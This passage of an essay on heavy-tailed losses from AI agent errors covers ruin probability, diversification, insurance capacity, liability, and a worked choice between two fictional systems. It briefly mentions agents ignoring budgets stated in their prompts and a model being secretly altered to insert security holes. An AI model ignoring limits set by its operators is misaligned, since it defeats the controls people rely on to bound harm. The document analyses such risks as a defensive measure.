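The chance of ruin within a year, or ten years, is much easier to work with. When losses have a power-law tail, a very large total nearly always comes mainly from one enormous loss. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (Liu and Mao, 2026) accordingly approximates the chance that total losses exceed a large amount x within t years as t times the yearly rate of single losses above x.

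Ruin within T years requires total losses above u, and it is certain if they exceed u + cT. When the reserves are much larger than the income over the period, these two conditions are almost equally likely, so

chance of ruin within T years ≈ λ × T × P(one loss exceeds u).

For ten incidents a year, a minimum loss of $1 million, α = 0.8 and reserves of $10 billion, this gives

10 × 1 × (1/10,000)^0.8 ≈ 0.0063,

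or about 0.6% a year. If the company pays out its profits, so that it starts every year with the same $10 billion, the chance is about 6% over ten years and 47% over a century. The approximation needs reserves far above the typical yearly total, which here is only tens of millions of dollars.

The company can reduce the chance tenfold by cutting its incidents to one a year. To get the same reduction by increasing reserves alone, it would need about 18 times as much (10^(1/0.8)), or $178 billion. The next table shows how much these results depend on the tail index.

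| Tail index | Chance of ruin in a year with $10 billion | Reserves needed for a 0.1% chance | Increase in reserves that cuts the chance tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 3.9% | $4.6 trillion | 46 times |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | $100 billion | 18 times |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | $10 billion | 10 times |
| 1.2 | 0.016% | $2.2 billion | 7 times |

The chance of ruin within a year changes smoothly as the tail index passes 1, where the mean becomes infinite, so an evaluator can use that probability without settling whether the mean is finite. But most tail indices from comparable fields lie between about 0.5 and 1.2, and as the index falls over most of that range, the required reserves rise from an amount that a large company could hold to more than any company is worth. Having fewer incidents reduces the chance of ruin in the same proportion at every tail index. A company that is unsure of its tail index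 can therefore predict the benefit of preventing errors much better than the benefit of holding more money.

### How losses grow with deployment

The same approximation shows what happens when a company runs more copies of an agent. With n independent incidents a year, the total loss that the company exceeds with a small probability p is about

θ × (n/p)^(1/α),

where θ is the smallest loss. High quantiles of the total therefore grow as n^(1/α). At α = 0.8, ten times the deployment means about 18 times the loss at the same level of probability.

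| Incidents a year | 99% quantile of the yearly total | The same, per incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $5.6 billion | $560 million |
| 100 | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 1,000 | $1.8 trillion | $1.8 billion |

Insurance normally depends on needing less in reserve per incident as the number of incidents grows. This happens when costs have a finite mean, because good and bad luck cancel out and the total cost eventually grows in proportion to the number of incidents. Here, each tenfold increase in incidents raises the reserves needed per incident by nearly 80%. If a company's incidents, income and reserves all grow tenfold, its yearly chance of ruin rises from 0.6% to about 1%.

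When α is below 1, typical totals grow at the same rate, as they did for system A. The median total therefore also becomes about 18 times as large when a large deployment grows tenfold.

Making each copy more reliable may not offset this growth. In the figures that Trout and colleagues cite, total AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, even though incidents per unit of use fell. At α = 0.8, doubling the incidents multiplies the 99% quantile by 2.4, so three years of doubling multiply it by about 13, even if individual incidents become no more severe.

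### When spreading exposure increases the risk

Investors reduce risk by dividing their money among many assets. Chen and colleagues show that dividing exposure among infinite-mean losses can do the reverse. For independent Pareto losses X₁, …, X_n with the same tail index of 1 or less, and shares θ₁, …, θ_n that add up to 1,

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θ_nX_n > x) ≥ P(X₁ > x) for every x.

If at least two shares are positive, the inequality is strict for all losses above the minimum. The concentrated position is therefore better for anyone who prefers smaller losses, including people who dislike risk.

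Splitting one exposure into two equal parts doubles the chance that a loss will be enormous, but each loss counts for only half as much. Halving a loss divides its chance of exceeding a given high level by 2^α. At α = 0.8, 2^α is only 1.74, so the split multiplies the chance of a very large total by 2/1.74, an increase of about 15%. Splitting the exposure ten ways raises the chance by 58%. At α = 1.2, 2^α is 2.3, and splitting the exposure in two lowers the chance by about 13%.

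At exactly α = 1, with a minimum loss of 1, the chance that the average of two losses exceeds x works out as

1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²),

compared with 1/x for a single loss. The chance of exceeding 10 is 11.5% instead of 10%, while the chance of exceeding 1,000 is almost unchanged.

The proof covers a wider class of losses than Pareto losses, but the losses must be identically distributed and either independent or negatively dependent, meaning that a small loss in one place does not make small losses elsewhere more likely. If the losses are Pareto only in the tail, the comparison still holds in the tail, provided that the smaller losses are at least as large as they would be under the same Pareto distribution.

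In a later paper, Chen and colleagues find that dividing the exposure more evenly makes the total loss larger. If the tail indices differ but are all at most 1, and the minimum losses are the same, it is best to put the whole exposure where the tail is lightest.

Liu and Mao extend the comparison to losses that arrive at random over time, as in the Cramér–Lundberg model. They find that spreading a fixed exposure can raise the chance of ruin within any stated period. The result holds under a condition that Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less satisfy. This condition implies that halving a loss threshold at most doubles how often losses exceed it. An infinite mean alone does not guarantee the result. In one process that Liu and Mao construct, spreading raises the risk at every loss level over long periods, but not at every level over a short one.

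### Using several AI models instead of one

The theorem assumes that splitting the exposure makes each loss smaller. This often isn't true of AI agents, so the theorem doesn't show that a company should rely on a single AI model.

Suppose a company divides its tasks equally between two models with the same error rate, and each error affects only the task in which it occurs. Each model now causes half as many incidents, but an incident costs as much as before. The total number of incidents and their sizes have the same distributions as before, so the total loss does too.

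The theorem does apply if a fault in a model affects all the customers using it. With two models, each serving half the customers, there are twice as many faults, each costing half as much. For the company with $10 billion in reserves, the annual chance of ruin rises from 0.63% with one model to 0.72% with two and about 1% with ten.

Caps on losses can reverse this result. Suppose contracts limit the loss from one fault to $15 billion if a single model serves everyone, and to $7.5 billion if two models each serve half the customers. With one model, the chance of ruin is still about 0.6% a year. With two, it drops to roughly 0.02%, because no single fault can use up the $10 billion and ruin requires at least two very expensive faults in the same year.

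Whether splitting makes ruin more likely depends on how the largest possible loss from one model compares with the reserves. If one model serving everyone could cause a loss of $10 trillion, it would have to be split into more than 1,000 independent models to bring the largest loss from each below $10 billion. Splitting it into only two or ten would make ruin more likely. Chen and colleagues' proof that spreading can still raise quantiles when losses are capped also requires a high enough cap. However, spreading cannot make capped losses worse at every level, because it leaves their finite mean unchanged.

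A second model can also help in ways other than splitting exposure. It may prevent some errors by reviewing the first model's actions, and it can shorten the disruption from an outage by taking over.

### Shared failures

Two models may fail together because they were trained on similar data, run on the same cloud service or follow the same malicious instruction. If they always fail together and by the same amount, splitting customers between them does not change the total loss, because the losses from the two halves add up to the original loss.

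With infinite-mean losses, complete sharing is therefore less harmful than complete independence, the reverse of the usual rule. Chen and colleagues also show that spreading still carries a penalty under mixtures of the two. When losses are capped, the usual rule applies again. In the example with the $15 billion limit, if both models share one incident in ten, the chance of ruin with two models rises from about 0.02% to 0.08% a year. Most of that risk comes from the shared incidents.

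Shared faults are most dangerous when each copy can do only limited harm. Suppose a company with $1 billion in reserves runs 10,000 copies of an agent, each with a spending limit of $1 million and a 1% chance per year of losing the full amount. If the copies fail independently, the company loses about $100 million a year and almost never more than $150 million. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that makes every copy lose its full limit, the company could lose $10 billion. That fault adds only 10% to the expected loss but accounts for almost all of the chance of ruin.

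Limits on individual copies therefore need to be combined with measures that stop copies from failing at the same time. For example, a developer could release updates to a small share of copies first, or set a spending limit for the whole fleet that the agents cannot change.

### What insurers can absorb

A company can add to its reserves by buying insurance, but insurers face the same problem with larger totals. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, including independent losses and a bounded maximum loss. The diversification results show that independence is not enough without the bound, because an insurer that adds independent infinite-mean risks can become less safe even if its reserves grow in proportion.

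Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public descriptions of cover instead of the contracts. They conclude that the clearest new obstacle is reliance on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. They also cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss from one customer but cannot easily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

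In the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns that losses could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the warning is not an estimate. But Sellers reports that insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

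In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues roughly estimate that catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They expect limited cover for catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above. For comparison, they put US losses from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage in the tens of billions and those from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion.

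If private markets could bear $20 billion, the company in the example would have a 0.36% chance each year of losses exceeding that amount, compared with 0.63% for its own $10 billion. At $50 billion, the chance would be 0.17%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that one company could use the whole market's capacity. The largest specialist AI policies currently cover only tens of millions of dollars per customer, although Trout and colleagues think cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

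A disaster can also become more expensive when it exceeds insurers' capacity. After September 11, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, which grounded flights and stopped construction projects whose lenders required that cover. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it led to a similar withdrawal. An exceedance curve based only on direct damage would leave out most of this loss.

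### Limits that need no probability

The reinsurer Gen Re argues that insurers cannot price the largest AI and cyber losses because they have no record from which to estimate a probability. Any figure a pricing model produces for these losses comes from an assumed distribution. Gen Re recommends limiting the losses in the contract instead.

Its example is an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, each with a limit of $2 million, that collects $150 million a year in premiums. Ordinary incidents cost about $50 million a year, which the insurer can estimate from its own records. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant. If somebody secretly altered the assistant's underlying model to insert security holes into their software, the insurer could owe up to $8 billion, or 53 years of premiums.

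Limiting each policy to $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier would reduce that maximum to $400 million, or about 2.7 years of premiums. The insurer can calculate the new maximum by counting customers, without knowing how likely the event is. If it had overlooked a supplier that all 10,000 customers used, the maximum would be $1 billion.

Capping the payout for each shared event is a sound way to protect an insurer whose losses may have no finite mean. It works only if the contract clearly defines a shared event, and it does not limit the yearly total. More importantly, the cap shifts losses to customers without reducing them. In the worst case, customers bear up to $7.6 billion that the insurer would otherwise have paid, in addition to their losses above the original $2 million limits.

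### Pools, catastrophe bonds and government cover

Trout and colleagues outline several ways to cover losses that ordinary insurers cannot. AI developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their principal if a specified disaster occurs. The money is set aside in advance, so payment does not depend on anyone's solvency. This also makes the bonds expensive, and they supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Governments could take on losses above a fixed amount.

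In the US, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of a nuclear accident's costs, reactor operators collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is the last layer. According to Trout and colleagues, this system has made the government a modest profit, whereas the government's terrorism insurance program is a subsidy, and there is evidence that it encourages carelessness.

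Companies and victims can have different interests in a mutual, where companies pool their reserves. Suppose three developers each have $10 billion and face the same independent losses as the company in the example. Separately, each has a 0.63% chance of ruin in a year, and the chance that at least one of them cannot pay its victims is about 1.9%. If they pool their $30 billion and pay all losses from it, the chance that the pool runs out is about 0.8%. Pooling cuts the chance that any victims go unpaid by more than half, but it makes each developer more likely to fail, and all three fail together.

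Developers with such losses may therefore refuse to join a pool that victims would want them to join. In Chen and colleagues' theoretical model of a risk-exchange market, companies with infinite-mean losses do not share them with one another, although they may transfer them to outsiders who tolerate more risk. A fixed maximum contribution, like the one that limits what each reactor operator must pay, would make joining less dangerous, but somebody else would have to bear the losses above the pool's limit.

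### Whose ruin?

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth. If a company with $10 billion causes $1 trillion in damage, it is ruined and the other $990 billion falls on victims, customers and taxpayers. Promises to compensate others without limit, such as those Anthropic has disclosed, don't change this, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains how this weakens the company's reasons to be careful. An expected government rescue has a similar effect.

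The size of the effect depends on how heavy the tail is. In the example with ten incidents a year and α = 0.8, a company with $10 billion bears an expected loss of about $275 million a year, counting each incident only up to $10 billion. If the harm to society can reach $10 trillion per incident, society's expected loss is about $1.2 billion a year. A safety measure that costs $400 million a year and prevents half of the incidents would save society about $610 million a year but the company only about $140 million, so a company that considered only its own losses would reject it.

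Trout proposes requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized mutual that would monitor their safety. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in such insurance, but he also explains how insurance can make companies less careful. In the example, a requirement to have $50 billion available in total would raise the expected loss that the developer or its insurers bear to about $395 million a year, which is still only a third of the harm. Because the tail is so heavy, most of the benefit would have to come from the monitoring.

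A regulator that limits a developer's probability of ruin therefore protects mainly the developer's owners and creditors. To protect everyone else, the regulator can use the same formula but replace the developer's reserves with a level of harm to society. In the example, the annual chance of a loss above $1 trillion is about 1 in 6,300, whether the developer holds $10 billion or $100 billion in reserves.

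## A deployment decision worked through

Suppose a company wants to automate one million tasks a year and can buy either system A or system B, both described in the section on benchmark scores. A errs on 2% of tasks and B on 4%. Every error costs at least $1,000, and the tail index of the error costs is 0.8 for A and 1.5 for B. These figures are fictional, and the calculations assume independent errors.

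### Comparing the criteria

A would make about 20,000 errors a year and B about 40,000. The chance that the largest of n independent costs stays below x is about e^(−n(θ/x)^α), where θ is the smallest cost. Setting this to one half gives the median largest loss of the year:

θ · (n/ln 2)^(1/α).

The other rows of the table come from the formulas in earlier sections.

| Criterion | System A | System B | Better system |
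| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors a year | 20,000 | 40,000 | A |
| 99% quantile of the cost per task | $2,400 | $2,500 | A |
| 99.9% quantile of the cost per task | $42,000 | $12,000 | B |
| Expected annual cost | infinite | $120 million | B |
| Median annual cost | about $1.3 billion | just under $120 million | B |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% of errors | infinite | $65,000 | B |
| Median largest loss of the year | $376 million | $1.5 million | B |
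| Chance of a single loss above $1 billion | 27% | 0.004% | B |
| Chance that the year's losses exceed $10 billion in reserves | about 6% | about 1 in 800,000 | B |
| Largest possible loss | unlimited | unlimited | neither |
| First-order dominance | – | – | neither |

System A makes fewer errors and has the lower 99% quantile of cost per task. The two systems' exceedance curves cross at about $2,700, which is roughly the 99.1% quantile, so an evaluator who compared the systems at the 99% quantile would choose A, and one who compared them at 99.9% would choose B. Both quantiles are correct, but an evaluator could not tell from either that A has a 27% chance each year of a loss above $1 billion.

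The case for B does not depend on A's expected cost being infinite. If no single loss could exceed $10 billion, A would still cost about $2.4 billion a year on average, 20 times as much as B.

A company would also count the value of the work. *RADE* (2026) proposes a score that weighs the value of correct answers against the expected cost of retries, human review and serious failures. When people disagree about how heavily to weight the cost, it recommends showing results for a range of weights. That is good advice when expected costs are finite, but A's expected cost is infinite, so A loses at every weight above zero. Showing results for a range of tail indices is more informative here.

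### Varying the weakest input

The test of 2,000 tasks put A's error rate between 1.5% and 2.7%. Over that range, A's chance of a billion-dollar loss varies from about 21% to 35%, but the tail index has a much larger effect on that chance.

| A's tail index | Expected annual cost | Median largest loss | Chance of a loss above $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | infinite | $376 million | 27% |
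| 0.95 | infinite | $50 million | 3.9% |
| 1.1 | $220 million | $11 million | 0.5% |
| 1.2 | $120 million | $5 million | 0.13% |

Even with an index of 1.1, A costs nearly twice as much as B on average and is about 125 times as likely to cause a billion-dollar loss. Their expected costs are equal at an index of 1.2, but A remains more likely to cause a billion-dollar loss until the index reaches about 1.45.

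B's index is also an estimate. If both systems had the same index, A would be better at every loss size, because it errs half as often. To make up for its extra errors at the $1 billion level, B needs an index only about 0.05 higher than A's. The choice therefore depends mainly on the gap between the two indices, so studying only the tail of the more worrying system is not enough.

### When the data allow both values

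Suppose A's record contains 20 tail losses and gives an estimated tail index of 0.8. The 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.15, so the true index could be 0.8, but it could also be 1.1.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) explains how to make decisions when the data fit several theories. Decision theorists agree that the first step is to discard any option that another one matches or beats whichever theory is true. If B's index is known to be 1.5, B has a lower expected cost and a lower chance of a billion-dollar loss than A at both values of A's index. A company that cares about those two criteria can choose B without determining A's index.

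The index matters more if B is unavailable and the company must choose between A and its present staff. Suppose the company will accept at most a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion. A meets that limit if the index is 1.1, which gives a 0.5% chance of such a loss, but not if the index is 0.8, which gives a 27% chance.

The evaluator can report only the range, a chance of 0.5% to 27%. Manski argues that scientists who want the public's trust should admit what they don't know, and that conclusions from weak assumptions can win wide agreement. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. The range would be enough to decide on deployment if the limit were 0.1% or 30%, but not when the limit is 1%, which lies inside the range.

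**Weighting the values.** Giving tail indices of 0.8 and 1.1 equal weight gives a chance of about 14%. Averaging the indices first would understate the chance, because an index of 0.95 gives only 3.9%. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, found that uncertainty about a model's parameters fattens the tail of its forecasts, even after the analyst has updated on new data. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* shows that any uncertainty about the tail index raises the share of total losses expected to come from the largest few.

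Weighting uses all the evidence and lets the company trade risk against benefit, but 20 losses give little guidance on the right weights. An evaluator can instead report the weight at which the decision changes. Here, A stays within the 1% limit only if the index of 0.8 gets a weight below about 2%, and a weight that low would be hard to defend. This approach does not work for expected cost, which is infinite if 0.8 has any weight above zero.

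The evaluator could act on the worse end of the range, 27%, which requires no weights and gives a developer less room to argue for a convenient answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a rule of this kind, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility, and says it appears too pessimistic. The rule's result also depends on which values the evaluator admits. The lower end of the 95% interval is 0.45, not 0.8, and at 0.45 A would cause about 40 separate billion-dollar losses a year. One remedy in the encyclopedia is to consider only the probabilities that meet a chosen standard of reliability. The evaluator should set that standard before seeing the result.

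Another way to avoid excessive pessimism is to minimize the largest regret, which is the gap between an option's result and the best result possible in the same circumstances. Suppose A would save the company $2 billion a year in labour, and the company counts each loss only up to $10 billion, which is what the company is worth. Deploying A would then gain about $1.8 billion a year on average at an index of 1.1 and lose about $0.4 billion at 0.8. A company that plans for the worse case would reject A, but one that minimizes regret would deploy it, because rejecting A could forgo $1.8 billion while deploying it could lose only $0.4 billion.

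Manski shows that when a planner can divide a population between two options, minimizing regret usually means using both. In this example, the company would give A about 81% of the tasks. But this result depends on ignoring losses above $10 billion. Without that limit, the possible regret from deploying A is infinite, and the company would give it none.

### Adding an enforced cap

Now suppose that the company can prevent any task from costing more than a fixed amount, so that every larger loss stops at the cap. The capped-mean formula from the section on expected-loss thresholds gives these expected annual costs:

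| Cap per task | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | infinite | $120 million |
| $1 million | $318 million | $117 million |
| $100,000 | $171 million | $112 million |
| $10,000 | $78 million | $95 million |

The cap removes most of A's expected cost but barely affects B's, because B's errors rarely cost much more than $10,000. If the cap is below about $20,000, A, the more accurate system, is again the better choice.

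A tight cap also makes the dispute over A's tail index less important. With a $10,000 cap, A would cost about $61 million a year at an index of 1.1 and $78 million at 0.8, both less than B's cost. A would cost more than B only if its index were below about 0.6. Building a reliable cap may be quicker than collecting the hundreds of tail losses needed to estimate the index.

Companies already sell controls of this kind. Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, for example, lets customers set an agent's permissions and spending limits in advance. In supply-chain experiments, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) found that a fixed budget cut total costs by 25% to 41%, depending on the model, because it stopped agents from overreacting with huge orders.

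A spending limit can fail to prevent most of the harm. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) simulated a customer-service agent that handled refunds, coupons, address changes and account deletions. A fixed spending limit reduced the average loss only from $302 to $287. A control that also considered the type of action reduced it to $147 while leaving the agent about as much freedom to act. The figures come from five simulated scenarios, but the problem should be more general, because a spending limit doesn't prevent wrongful account deletions.

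A written limit also gives no protection unless the software enforces it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight's faulty trading software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes when it had only 212 to fill. The account that received the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not linked it to any control that could stop new orders. Staff had to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight built up positions worth billions of dollars and lost more than $460 million.

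AI agents can have the same weakness. *Agent Contracts* (2026) explains that an agent may ignore a budget stated in its prompt, but software outside the agent can count its steps or calls and stop it. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) report in *Bounded Loops* that they found six limits in their own work that they had declared but never enforced.

The evaluator should therefore work out how often the cap can fail before the ranking changes. With the $10,000 cap, A remains cheaper than B as long as the cap fails in fewer than about one error in 140, assuming that a failed cap lets a loss reach $10 billion and that failures are unrelated to the size of the loss.

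The company would also need a daily limit for the whole system, because a shared fault that made every task fail for a day could cost $27 million even with the $10,000 cap.

### Choosing a criterion

The right criterion depends on the deployment as well as the system. Xu and colleagues point out that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a regulated financial workflow. In their scoring of agents' actions, leaving out irreversibility lowered the rank correlation from 0.948 to 0.751, more than leaving out any other feature. This is partly because their formula multiplies everything else by irreversibility, but it still makes sense to ask first whether somebody can undo the agent's actions.

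When staff can undo mistakes and an enforced cap limits the cost of the rest, expected cost is a good criterion. The mean is finite, ordinary error bars work on large samples, and the company can weigh expected cost directly against the value of the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor. The company should test the cap and the recovery process as thoroughly as the model. If a $10,000 cap is reliable, the company should choose A.

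If losses are uncapped but the company bears all of them itself, it should compare A and B by the chance that a year's losses exceed its reserves and by a high quantile of the annual total. Weighting the possible tail indices is reasonable here because the company bears the losses if it chooses the weights badly. If the company has $10 billion in reserves, A has about a 6% chance of ruining it each year, so it should choose B.

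Few large losses are entirely private, though. Knight's erroneous orders made up more than 20% of the trading in 75 stocks, and the SEC found that some other investors got worse prices as a result.

If a system could harm outsiders on a large scale, a regulator should limit the yearly chance of losses above each of several sizes. The limits should apply to all copies of the system together. The regulator should act on the higher end of the risk estimates that the evidence supports, and should ignore the developer's reserves and insurance.

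For example, the limits might be a 1% chance of a loss above $100 million, 0.1% above $1 billion and 0.01% above $10 billion. A fails even at an index of 1.1, with a 6% chance of a loss above $100 million. B passes at its estimated index of 1.5, but it would fail if its true index were below about 1.32. To rule that out with a 95% interval, the developer would need data on about 270 tail losses. Without that data, the developer should not deploy B at this scale unless an enforced cap limits the damage or other evidence shows that it is limited.

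If a deployment fits more than one description, the evaluator should apply the criterion for the most dangerous one. An agent that mostly edits documents but can also send money from customers' accounts counts as a system that can harm outsiders.

### What an evaluation report should state

A reader needs the following to check a conclusion about the cost of errors:

- whose losses the report counts, in what unit, and over how many tasks;
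- the error rate, and the number of losses above several fixed amounts, with intervals;
- the largest loss and its share of the total;
- the tail index with its interval, the tail cut-off, the number of losses above it, and the results at other cut-offs;
- every cap, with its amount, whether software enforces it or the analyst only assumes it, and how often it failed in tests;
- which faults could affect many tasks or customers at once;
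- the decision criterion, the limit, and the tail index or cap at which the decision would change;
- the kinds of task and failure that the tests left out.

The report should also identify the version of the system tested. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks developers whether their results come from a different version than the released one, and whether they ran evaluations that they did not report. Both questions are especially important when costs are heavy-tailed, because leaving out one bad run can remove most of the recorded cost.

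A plot of the tail is also worth including. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares methods for controlling agents by plotting the risk cost that each method exceeds at different small probabilities. Its costs are scores, but the same plot would work for dollars. A reader could see A and B cross on such a plot, which no single average would show.

### Signs of a hidden tail

Readers should be suspicious of an expected cost with a narrow error bar and no stated cap, particularly if the average rose as the developer collected more data. The developer may have fitted a lognormal distribution without comparing it with a power law.

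Removing outliers can also hide the tail. If an evaluator dropped the costliest 10% of each system's errors and multiplied the average cost of the rest by the number of errors, A would appear to cost $69 million a year and B $71 million. This comparison leaves out the losses that make A dangerous.

Sometimes the tail disappears because the analyst treats very small probabilities as zero, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to the 18th century. The result depends on whether the probability is measured per error or per year. For system A, a cutoff of one in a million per error excludes losses above $32 billion. The same cutoff per year excludes only losses above $7.5 quadrillion, far more than the world economy could lose.

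Other warning signs are a severity scale with no count of cases in its top level, a single quantile with no explanation of why the analyst chose it, and a maximum loss equal to the insurance limit. Reporting that testing found no catastrophic failures is also uninformative without the number of tasks. System A would complete a 2,000-task test without a billion-dollar loss more than 99.9% of the time.
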